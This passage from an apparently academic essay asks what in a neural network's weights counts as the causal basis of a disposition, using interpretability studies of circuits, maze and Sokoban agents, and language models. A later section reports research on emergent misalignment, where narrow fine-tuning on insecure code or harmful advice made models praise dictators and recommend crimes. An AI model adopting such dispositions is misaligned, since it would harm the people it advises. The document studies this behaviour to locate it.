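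Minimality also depends on how we divide the network. Mackie noted that a condition can be minimal under one analysis of the factors and not another. If we split each unit into two halves that each output 0.5, then both halves of A, one half of B and one half of C form a minimal sufficient set. This set draws on all three units, although the set of all three whole units is not minimal. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that complex systems have no unique natural decomposition. They recommend judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If they are right, a network has a minimal basis only relative to a choice of components. The original definition avoids this difficulty because it does not require minimality.

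### Proportionality

Yablo's condition is that a cause should be neither too specific nor too general for its effect. *Proportionality* (2021) retells his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets, who pecks at a scarlet one. It is better to say that the target's red color caused her to peck than that its scarlet color did, because she would have pecked at other shades of red too.

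Yablo makes this more precise in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first occurred without the second. A cause must screen off anything it is part of, and none of its parts may screen it off. "Part" covers less specific conditions as well as physical parts, so Socrates's drinking the hemlock is part of his guzzling it.

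This condition excludes the complex of all three units. If A and B had responded without C, the network would still have acted, so the pair screens off the trio. But if A had responded without B, C would still have responded and the network would still have acted, so A also screens off the pair. This happens because the test holds the rest of the network as it actually is, which is the same assumption that made a single unit seem sufficient before.

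The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* describes a version that avoids this problem by selecting the most general causally sufficient condition. For our network, that condition is that the outputs on the stimulus add up to at least 2. By this standard, the property that all three units respond is too specific.

However, the condition may then become too general to explain anything. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, warns that proportionality can favor explanations at so high a level that they are almost empty. The network acts exactly when its outputs add up to at least 2, so having outputs that do so on the stimulus is hardly different from being disposed to act on it. Someone who kept looking for a more general sufficient property would end up with the disposition itself and would no longer have a distinct basis for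 it.

How serious this is depends on whether proportionality is a condition on causes or on good explanations. The survey reports that few philosophers make the truth of a causal claim depend on it. Yablo states it as a requirement in the paper on superproportionality, but he had earlier treated it as a reason to prefer one candidate cause over another. If it is only a reason for preference, an unnecessarily large basis is still a basis, though a less informative one.

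Yablo warns against a stricter condition, superproportionality, which requires that no other candidate screen off a cause. In our network, each pair of units would screen off the other two pairs, so no pair would count as a cause. Yablo estimates how often candidates would eliminate one another in this way, assuming that each candidate has a 50% chance of screening off any other. With three candidates, the chance that all are eliminated is 82%.

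### Making a difference

In Woodward's framework, as the survey describes it, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Switching off A, B and C together stops the network from acting, so together they make a difference. Switching off one of them makes no difference unless another is already off.

A researcher who removed one unit at a time would therefore see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the units had no role in the behavior. In the larger version of the network, they would have to switch off 1,001 of the 3,000 units at once to see any effect. Single ablations can show that a component matters but cannot establish that it is irrelevant.

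In *Causation in biology*, Woodward (2010) also discusses stability, the extent to which a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. Stability lets us compare sets that suffice only in some states of the rest. A and B suffice as long as C outputs at least 0. A alone suffices only when B and C contribute at least 1 between them, which is a more demanding condition. All three together suffice whatever the network's history or surroundings, provided that the part that adds up their outputs works normally.

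A larger set S tends to be more stable because fewer components remain outside it to vary, but a smaller one better satisfies minimality. No set can be best in both respects when the network has spare units, so researchers have to decide how much variation in the other components a basis should withstand.

### Whether a scattered complex is a property

A critic could accept these conditions and still object that thousands of small contributions across a network are only a list, not a genuine property. Lewis and the philosopher Jaegwon Kim had a similar worry about disjunctive properties, such as having either P or Q. McKitrick reports Kim's argument that a disjunction of very different properties may be unfit to appear in causal laws. Her example is provocativeness. An animal might become aggressive because something is red, or oscillates, or smells of blood. Things that meet any one of these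 conditions need not have much in common, so it is hard to believe that they share a property that figures in causal laws.

A distributed basis, however, is a conjunction of conditions, each of which is that a particular weight has a certain value. A network must satisfy all of these conditions to have the property, so any two networks that have it are alike in many respects. Unlike adding alternatives to a disjunction, adding conditions to a conjunction lets in fewer kinds of things. It does not matter how many weights there are or how far apart they are. The bonding of a glass also consists of a vast number of bonds spread throughout the object, and philosophers readily accept it as the basis of fragility.

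Disjunctions reappear when we describe what different sufficient sets have in common. Saying that at least two of the three units respond means that A and B do, or A and C do, or B and C do. McKitrick replies to Lewis and Kim that describing a property with "or" does not make it disjunctive in a troubling sense. For example, being a male cat or a female cat is just being a cat. Opiates differ in structure, but they form a reasonable kind because they all bind to the same type of receptor in the brain. We can also describe the condition on the units simply, by saying that their outputs add up to at least 2, and the network actually computes this sum.

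A large network may not compute any such convenient quantity. Yablo quotes W. V. Quine, who thought that the physiological states that would count as a cat's wanting to get onto a roof form a "gerrymandered" range, which no manageable anatomical description could capture. The weight sets that would make an agent pursue a coin might be just as varied. It would then be doubtful that having one or another of them is a natural property. But Prior and colleagues hold that having some basis or other is the disposition, not its basis. The basis in a particular agent is the conjunction of weights it actually has.

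## The whole weight set or a localized circuit

The two obvious candidates for the causal basis of a disposition in a real network are the whole weight set and a circuit that researchers have identified as responsible for the behavior.

### Arguments for the whole weight set

The whole weight set is certainly sufficient for anything the network does. Choosing it also requires no assumption about the rest of the network, because no learned part is left out that could interfere. Anyone who proposes a smaller set has to specify what the remaining components may do.

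Another argument is that most networks use nearly all their weights every time they run. In an ordinary transformer, every head and MLP applies its full matrices at every position, whatever the text is about. The main exceptions are the initial vectors of tokens that are not in the prompt.

This argument is weaker for mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative MLPs in each layer and send each token through only a few of them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) studied one such model, OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights but uses only about 1 billion for each token. The whole weight set is still sufficient for what OLMoE does, but much of it may do nothing on a short prompt.

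The main objection is that the whole weight set would be the basis of every disposition the network has, so a model's disposition to close quotation marks would have the same basis as its disposition to translate French. Different dispositions can share a basis, as electrical and thermal conductivity do in metals, but that shared basis explains why good conductors of electricity tend to be good conductors of heat. The weight set doesn't explain why one intervention destroys a behavior and a similar one leaves it intact.

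Xu studied a small model trained to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Setting the outputs of four particular heads to zero reduced its accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while doing the same to four randomly chosen heads in the same layer had no effect. The whole weight set includes the weights of both groups, so citing it gives no reason to expect this difference.

### Arguments for a circuit

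If the four heads are the basis, or the main part of it, we should expect the difference. We can also use circuits to tell one disposition from another, because different behaviors may depend on different components.

Identifying a localized circuit also shows an engineer where to intervene. Williams and colleagues regard this as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, which identify the parts responsible for a phenomenon and so clarify how to change it. Suppose an engineer wants an agent to stop pursuing coins but still jump over obstacles. If the engineer learned that the basis is the whole weight set, they would know only that changing some of the weights might work.

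Small circuits also occur in larger models. Xu looked for the heads behind induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as by predicting B after "A B … A". A group of three to six heads was necessary in every model studied, but the evidence from the largest models is limited because their baseline scores on the test were only 1% to 5%.

The main objection to the circuit answer is that a circuit suffices only with the other weights in place. Four heads on their own could not process a prompt or produce a token. When researchers say they have run a circuit by itself, they have run the whole network with some components' outputs replaced.

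### A circuit of 26 heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made an early and influential attempt to test whether a circuit was sufficient, complete and free of unnecessary parts. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object.

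Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, so the model's strong disposition was to prefer the indirect object to the subject. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task in its own run.

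To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They made a second version of a sentence with three unrelated names. Then they ran the model on the original, but along one route from a head to a later component, they substituted the head's output from the second version. If the gap between the logits fell sharply, that route had carried information the model needed.

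They started with direct routes from heads to the logits and found three "name mover" heads, which copy the name they attend to. Next they found four heads that change the name movers' queries, reducing their attention to the repeated name. They traced the inputs of those four back to earlier heads that detect the repetition. Together, these heads find the name that occurs twice, steer attention away from it and copy the other one.

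The full circuit has 26 heads, including two that make the correct name less likely and eight backup heads that take over name moving when the regular name movers are missing. Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1% of all head and token-position pairs, because each head matters only at certain positions. For a causal basis, the better figure is 18% of the model's 144 heads, since a head has the same weights at every position.

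### Three scores and three conditions

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Each resembles a condition on causal bases. Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the average gap between the logits when the researchers replace each head's output outside a given set with its average.

Faithfulness corresponds to sufficiency. It measures how far the circuit's performance is from the model's:

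|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| = 0.46

The circuit retained 87% of the original gap. Whether that is enough depends on the manifestation. If the disposition is to prefer "Mary" to "John", an average gap of about 3.1 is ample, although the circuit may still fail on some sentences. The circuit is not quite sufficient if the manifestation must be a preference for "Mary" exactly as strong as the full model's.

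Completeness corresponds to Lewis's requirement that a basis include everything the object's own properties contribute. Suppose a model has two separate circuits and either can do the task. The first would be perfectly faithful, yet it would leave out half of what the model uses. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads, *K*, from both the circuit and the model, and compared what was left:

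|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

This difference should be small for every *K*. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested only some of them. The difference was small for random subsets and whole classes of heads, but it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original gap, when they chose heads one by one to make it as large as possible. The circuit therefore failed the hardest test of completeness.

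A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads shows why faithfulness is not enough. Its performance was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but even removing random subsets of heads showed that it was incomplete.

Minimality corresponds to the condition, adapted from Mackie, that each part be needed in some sufficient set. For every head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing the head as well changed the gap by at least 1% of its original size. This is a weaker result than Mackie's condition requires, because a head can change the gap by 1% without ever changing which name scores higher.

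The minimality score also ignores the direction of the effect, so the two heads that make the correct name less likely pass the minimality test. These heads seem unnecessary for preferring "Mary". They do belong in the basis if the manifestation is giving "Mary" a particular probability, because Prior and colleagues require the basis of a probabilistic disposition to suffice for the chance of the response.

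### Whether the rest of the network is background

Throughout these tests, Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place. Removing any one MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads alone are not sufficient. One response is that the heads are the basis and the MLPs are only a background condition, like the oxygen a fire needs.

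Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism* discusses a well-known example that casts doubt on this distinction. Lightning starts a forest fire. Forest rangers would say the lightning caused it and the oxygen was a mere condition. But scientists from a Venus where lightning is common and oxygen is rare might say the oxygen caused it. The fire depends on both, and the two groups differ only in what they take for granted. Lewis called the rules people use to single out one cause "principles of invidious discrimination" and said his theory was about causes in general.

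The more traditional distinction between triggering events and standing conditions does not help either, because the prompt is the trigger and the weights of the heads and of the MLPs are both standing conditions. *The Material Mind* also defends John Stuart Mill's view that standing conditions are causes as much as triggers are. For example, a constant voltage and a wire's resistance together determine the current.

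The comparison with oxygen also fails because oxygen is in the air around the wood, so it can be left out of the basis of the wood's flammability. The MLPs are part of the network that has the disposition, so Lewis's requirement of completeness includes them in the basis even if we have little interest in them.

Perhaps experiments can separate a circuit from its background without relying on anyone's interests. Replacing a component's output with an average removes whatever varies across the averaged sentences and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. If they had used the original sentences, the averages would have preserved the information that one name was repeated, and heads that detect repetition might have looked like background.

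So the boundary depends on which comparison researchers choose, much as whether we call lightning or oxygen the cause of a fire depends on what is normal on a planet. Once they have chosen, their interests do not determine whether replacing a head's output changes the gap. A circuit is an objective answer to a question such as "Which heads make the model prefer Mary to John in sentences of this form?", which is narrower than "What about this network suffices for it to prefer Mary?"

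One could also count how many behaviors each component supports, and treat those that support a great many as background. The distinction would still be based on facts about the network, but it would be a matter of degree. Some heads in the indirect-object circuit are induction heads, which researchers already knew from a different behavior, so even some of the circuit's parts are not specific to the task.

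The circuit is still worth singling out. Bebb and Beebee cite Christopher Hitchcock's proposal that selecting causes helps people identify useful interventions. That justifies reporting the heads separately from the MLPs, but not excluding the MLPs from the basis.

### Networks trained with few connections

The GPT-2 circuit consists of whole attention heads, each with many thousands of weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) obtained much finer circuits by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

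They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that reached a target loss when every other node was fixed at its average. A node is a single neuron or channel that a component reads or writes. The target was usually a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

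One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP produces one signal that marks the position of the opening quotation mark and another that indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find that mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

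Gao and colleagues also removed the circuits and left everything else in place, and performance on the tasks collapsed. The circuits were therefore necessary as well as sufficient, at least when the other nodes stayed at their averages.

A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on ordinary text. This is closer to the philosophical requirement that a basis work in every permitted state of the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits do not fully pass the test. They also rescaled the final logits after removing nodes and were unsure whether this was legitimate.

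A task about closing nested lists provides better evidence that the circuits belong to the full models. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If the full model does the same, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list could also make it use too many.

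Later work suggests that the units of explanation can be even smaller. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a method for models not trained to be sparse. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the model's MLPs. It reproduces the MLPs' outputs using a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as a word beginning with D.

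For a given prompt, the researchers then hold the model's attention patterns fixed and add error terms to correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are active features, the prompt's tokens, error terms and possible outputs. The strength of the connection from a source *s* to a target *t* is

*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is the activation of *s*, and *w* is the weight of the link from *s* to *t* on that prompt.

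In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for 36 + 59 contained separate paths for the sum's approximate size and its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed.

Full graphs can have millions of connections, so researchers keep only the most influential parts. Ameisen and colleagues evaluate what remains with a completeness score, which estimates how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. This score is different from Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion. For one prompt about an acronym, the score depended on the number of nodes.

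| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The score rises gradually as nodes are added, with no obvious point where the circuit ends. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.87 takes more than four times as many nodes. The paper's simplified diagrams leave out still more, including parts the researchers call "boring" but necessary, such as features that mark a prompt as a math problem. Here the researchers openly draw the line between circuit and background according to what they find interesting.

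Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the mechanism. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on the correct option, but not how the model had picked out that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied attribution graphs to a model that processes images and text. It again fixed the attention patterns, and it relied on human experts to derive the final circuit.

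An attribution graph is not a causal basis, because it describes activations on one prompt and a basis must exist before any prompt arrives. Researchers have also tried to describe the lasting connections between features, but many of these connections join features that are never active together, so they have no effect on what the model does.

### Finding a basis or creating one

A sparse network's small circuits are partly a product of its training, but they are still real, since training creates the causal bases of all a network's learned dispositions. Researchers who examine a sparse network therefore find bases that it actually has, but they cannot assume that an ordinary network with the same disposition has a similar basis. For example, a wine glass and an eggshell are both fragile, but studying the shell reveals little about the bonding of the glass.

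The same problem affects substitutes for parts of existing models. Without error corrections, Ameisen and colleagues' best substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest cases. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a closer match in an image generator, whose images stayed qualitatively the same, though not identical, when all 32 of its MLPs were replaced. But even a perfect match in output would not show that the substitute works in the same way. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the substitute and the original. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers.

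Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that sparse and ordinary networks work alike. Ordinary models of similar ability also make mistakes on long nested lists, as one would expect from the sparse circuit. However, two different mechanisms could share this weakness.

A more direct test used "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one. The researchers trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that runs combining layers from both models would still work. They then changed one channel in the sparse model from "double quote" to "single quote" and translated the change into the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. In a similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was smaller.

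These results suggest that the ordinary model has some counterpart to the sparse model's channel, but they do not show that it is localized. A bridge can translate a change in one channel into small changes across the ordinary model's whole residual stream, so a compact basis in the sparse model could correspond to a distributed basis in the ordinary one.

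## Attempts to locate the basis of a trained goal

Pursuing a goal takes a series of actions that vary with the circumstances, so a circuit that chooses a single token, such as the right quotation mark, reveals little about what underlies a goal-disposition. A few studies have looked inside networks that pursue a target over many steps, or that misbehave in many different settings. Their results are easy to misread, because an experiment can show how an agent reaches a target without showing why it pursues that target.

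### Locating a target and seeking it

Imagine an agent that gives each possible move the score

*g* × (distance to *c* before the move − distance to *c* after it)

where *c* is the place where the network represents the coin as being, and *g* is a number that training has fixed. The value of *c* changes from level to level, so it is an activation, while *g* is a weight. If *g* is positive, moves towards the coin score highest and the agent pursues it. If *g* is zero, the agent ignores the coin, and if *g* is negative, it flees.

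Researchers often look for something like *c* with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact, such as the coin's location, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry this information, but it would work just as well on an agent that ignores the coin or flees from it.

Researchers can also change *c* and see whether the agent changes course. If it does, the network uses *c*, but this doesn't show that the agent pursues coins, because an agent that flees from coins would change course too. If the agent heads for the false location that *c* now encodes, the experiment confirms that it pursues coins but doesn't show which part of the network makes it do so.

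Steering of this kind is also limited because setting an activation to a chosen value shows what that value can do, which may differ from what normally happens. Pushing a car makes it move, but cars normally move because of their engines. Showing that a state normally produces a behavior also requires evidence that the state occurs along with the behavior, and that the behavior weakens or stops without it.

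The causal basis of the pursuit has to include *g*. It must also include the weights that compute *c* to meet Lewis's requirement of completeness, because an agent that could not locate the coin would not reliably reach it. But those weights alone are not a basis, since an agent that flees from coins could have the same ones.

### Cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early search for a trained goal. The researchers studied a convolutional network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. During training, the cheese always lay within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. The researchers tested the network on about 5,000 mazes in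 which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and often headed for the corner in the rest. Using three measures of distance, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese.

Among 128 channels about halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 whose activations were high at the cheese's location. They replaced these activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The channels therefore influence the route mainly by tracking the cheese.

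The researchers could also redirect the agent by editing that layer by hand. Setting just one of its 32,768 activations to 5.5 often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each square. Across small mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they had not found.

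The researchers describe the channels as representations of the agent's goal, but the evidence fits a more modest description: the channels play the role of *c*. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. It also ignored the cheese when the researchers copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner. The network can therefore represent cheese at a location without the agent going there.

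In another experiment, researchers subtracted a network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the result a cheese vector. Removing this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Adding the vector did not make the agent seek the cheese more strongly. Both results are consistent with the vector representing where the cheese is, rather than how strongly to seek it.

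A follow-up on the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the last convolutional layer, where many channels correspond to directions such as "go up" or "go right". When the cheese lay outside its usual region, these channels often pointed to the top right rather than to the cheese. Since the middle layers track the cheese and this last layer often points elsewhere, the weights between them are a natural place to look for whatever plays the role of *g*.

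### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays the game well although its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works. For each square of the 8 × 8 board, they trained probes to predict the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it.

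The probes used only the 32 activations at the square they were making a prediction about, and they did far better than probes that used the board itself. Their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Forcing the agent to stand still for five steps gave it 15 extra rounds of computation and made the predictions more accurate. This suggests that the network constructs a plan and improves it before acting.

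To test whether the plan affects behavior, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probes' vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in 200 levels of each type, with random vectors as a control.

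| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan clearly influences the agent, but the control condition is noisy because some random vectors worked much better than others. A later version of *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also objects that Bush and colleagues evaluated their probes on simple levels, most of which required no long-term planning.

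In every level the table counts as a success, the agent still put all the boxes on their targets. The edits changed how the agent reached its goal but not the goal itself. Something other than the plan must therefore make the agent seek the targets, by making its plans end at them.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* comes closer to locating the basis of a trained goal by examining the weights of a network trained to play Sokoban. Some of the network's channels mark the direction in which a box will move from each square. The filters that connect these channels encode how each action changes a position, and extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps so another can form.

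These filters are part of the network's standing state, and they help explain why its plans lead to targets, because the network starts building routes at the targets. The filters and whatever weights mark the targets as starting points are therefore better candidates for the causal basis than any plan. One could test this by altering the weights so that routes grow backwards from another kind of square and checking whether the agent pushes boxes there.

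### A language model looking for a square

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined tests of behavior with probes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a grid written as text and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

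The model also sometimes went for keys it did not need. When a grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt for these grids explained that keys open doors, so the instructions may have partly caused this behaviour.

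The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A probe with a hidden layer identified up to 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. On average, the reconstructed goal was less than two steps from the real one. After the model had reasoned about its move, the grid was harder to recover, but accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

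The reconstructed maps offer a way to distinguish an agent that isn't pursuing the goal from one that is mistaken about where it is. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been optimal if the reconstructed map had been correct. Some of this agreement is probably chance, since two of the four directions are often optimal on an open grid. Overall, the moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed maps (about 87% against 82.5%), so the model cannot have been acting on exactly the map that the probe recovered.

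Arghal and colleagues used patching, which here meant copying activations between runs that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Patching all layers at once did change it, but doing so at the positions of the grid's tokens is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid. They conclude that no single layer they tested holds the information that determines the move.

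Even a successful patch would still have concerned the model's representation of the goal's location. This model seeks the square because it is prompted to, so the basis of that disposition must include weights that turn an instruction into goal-seeking behavior. An experiment on those weights would keep the grid the same and change the instruction, for example from reaching the square to avoiding it.

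### Broad misbehavior after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, lets researchers compare a network before and after it acquires a disposition. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is less clearly a goal than seeking cheese is, because the harmful answers need not all promote a single outcome. But it is a broad disposition, and we can know exactly which weights changed to produce it.

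In many of these experiments, the researchers freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them, called an adapter. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, changes the output of a weight matrix *W* on an input *x* from *Wx* to

*Wx* + *b*(*a* · *x*)

where *a* and *b* are vectors. The adapter measures how strongly one pattern, *a*, is present in the input, and adds another pattern, *b*, in proportion. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that a single adapter of this kind can be enough to cause emergent misalignment.

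The adapter explains why the fine-tuned model misbehaves and the original does not. In Mackie's terms, the original weights are part of the causal field for this comparison. However, the adapter is not the complete basis, because it cannot produce text without the original weights, which turn *b* into fluent, harmful advice.

Several findings suggest that the original model already contains much of what the disposition needs. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on different datasets represent general misalignment along the same direction in their activations. A model can also learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that solution is less stable and less efficient than the general one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's activations before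 the narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components involved in emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far patching a head's output into the original model moved that model's activations in the direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the outputs of the same heads in the original model.

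| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These heads contribute to the misbehavior during normal operation, which steering alone could not show. However, the test used only nine prompts, and substantial misbehavior remained. Haseeb and Tahir do not claim that the heads form a complete or minimal circuit. They also note that a head's output reflects changes earlier in the network, so replacing that output does not reveal which altered weights are responsible.

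Nadaf's experiments on a larger Qwen model show that a direction that can produce misaligned answers may not be what normally produces them. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical answers after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in the residual stream gave a small set of directions that were similar across four unrelated subjects. Adding these directions to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

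Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned reduced the misbehavior by 36%. If they were its only cause, removing them should have stopped it. Nadaf notes that the remaining misbehavior may arise by other routes, or that the removal may have been too weak. Either way, the success of the injection does not show that the directions are the main cause in the fine-tuned model.

Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning had a much larger effect, cutting misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But a disposition may need something to form that is not part of its basis. For example, a glass needs a furnace to become fragile, but the furnace is not part of what makes it break. The intervention also eliminated the narrow bad behavior that the data would otherwise have taught, so it may have prevented the model from learning to give bad advice of any kind.

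Attempts to use these directions to find the disposition in the weights failed. In one test, Nadaf removed the directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream, but the edited model began to misbehave at the same injected dose as before. In another, Nadaf subtracted the part of the fine-tuning's weight change that lay along the directions. That part was only 0.3% of the total, and subtracting it did not make the broad misbehavior less common.

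*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changes a model's weights in similar directions, and that blending the weights of two fine-tuned models produces a model that is still harmful. Nadaf also found a set of weight directions that several fine-tuned models share, but did not try editing them after training, which would test more directly whether they belong to the basis.

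### What it would take to read a goal from the weights

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. He distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a particular time, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network, activations encode occurrent attitudes and weights encode dispositional ones. Encoding dispositional attitudes in the weights fits the requirement that a causal basis exist before the stimulus arrives.

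Chalmers stresses that a network could have a proposition as a belief or as a goal, so finding the proposition in the network is not enough to show that it is a goal. The maze channels, for example, indicate that the cheese is at a certain location. This is closer to a belief, and an agent that wanted to avoid cheese would need the same belief.

Telling beliefs from goals requires looking at how the network uses them. Chalmers cites the principle that a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in a way that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Steering experiments can apply this principle. If researchers alter an agent's belief about where the cheese is and the agent goes to the false location, they have some evidence that it wants to reach the cheese. But this doesn't show which weights are the basis of that goal.

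Chalmers describes a method that works on a network's weights, but he notes that it applies to beliefs and not yet to goals. Researchers found a middle layer that was important when a language model answered that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and they retrained that layer to produce "Rome". The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the new belief was fragile. When given "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) takes a step towards Chalmers's program by calculating how strongly each neuron supports various propositions, but it considers only reasons for belief, not reasons for action.

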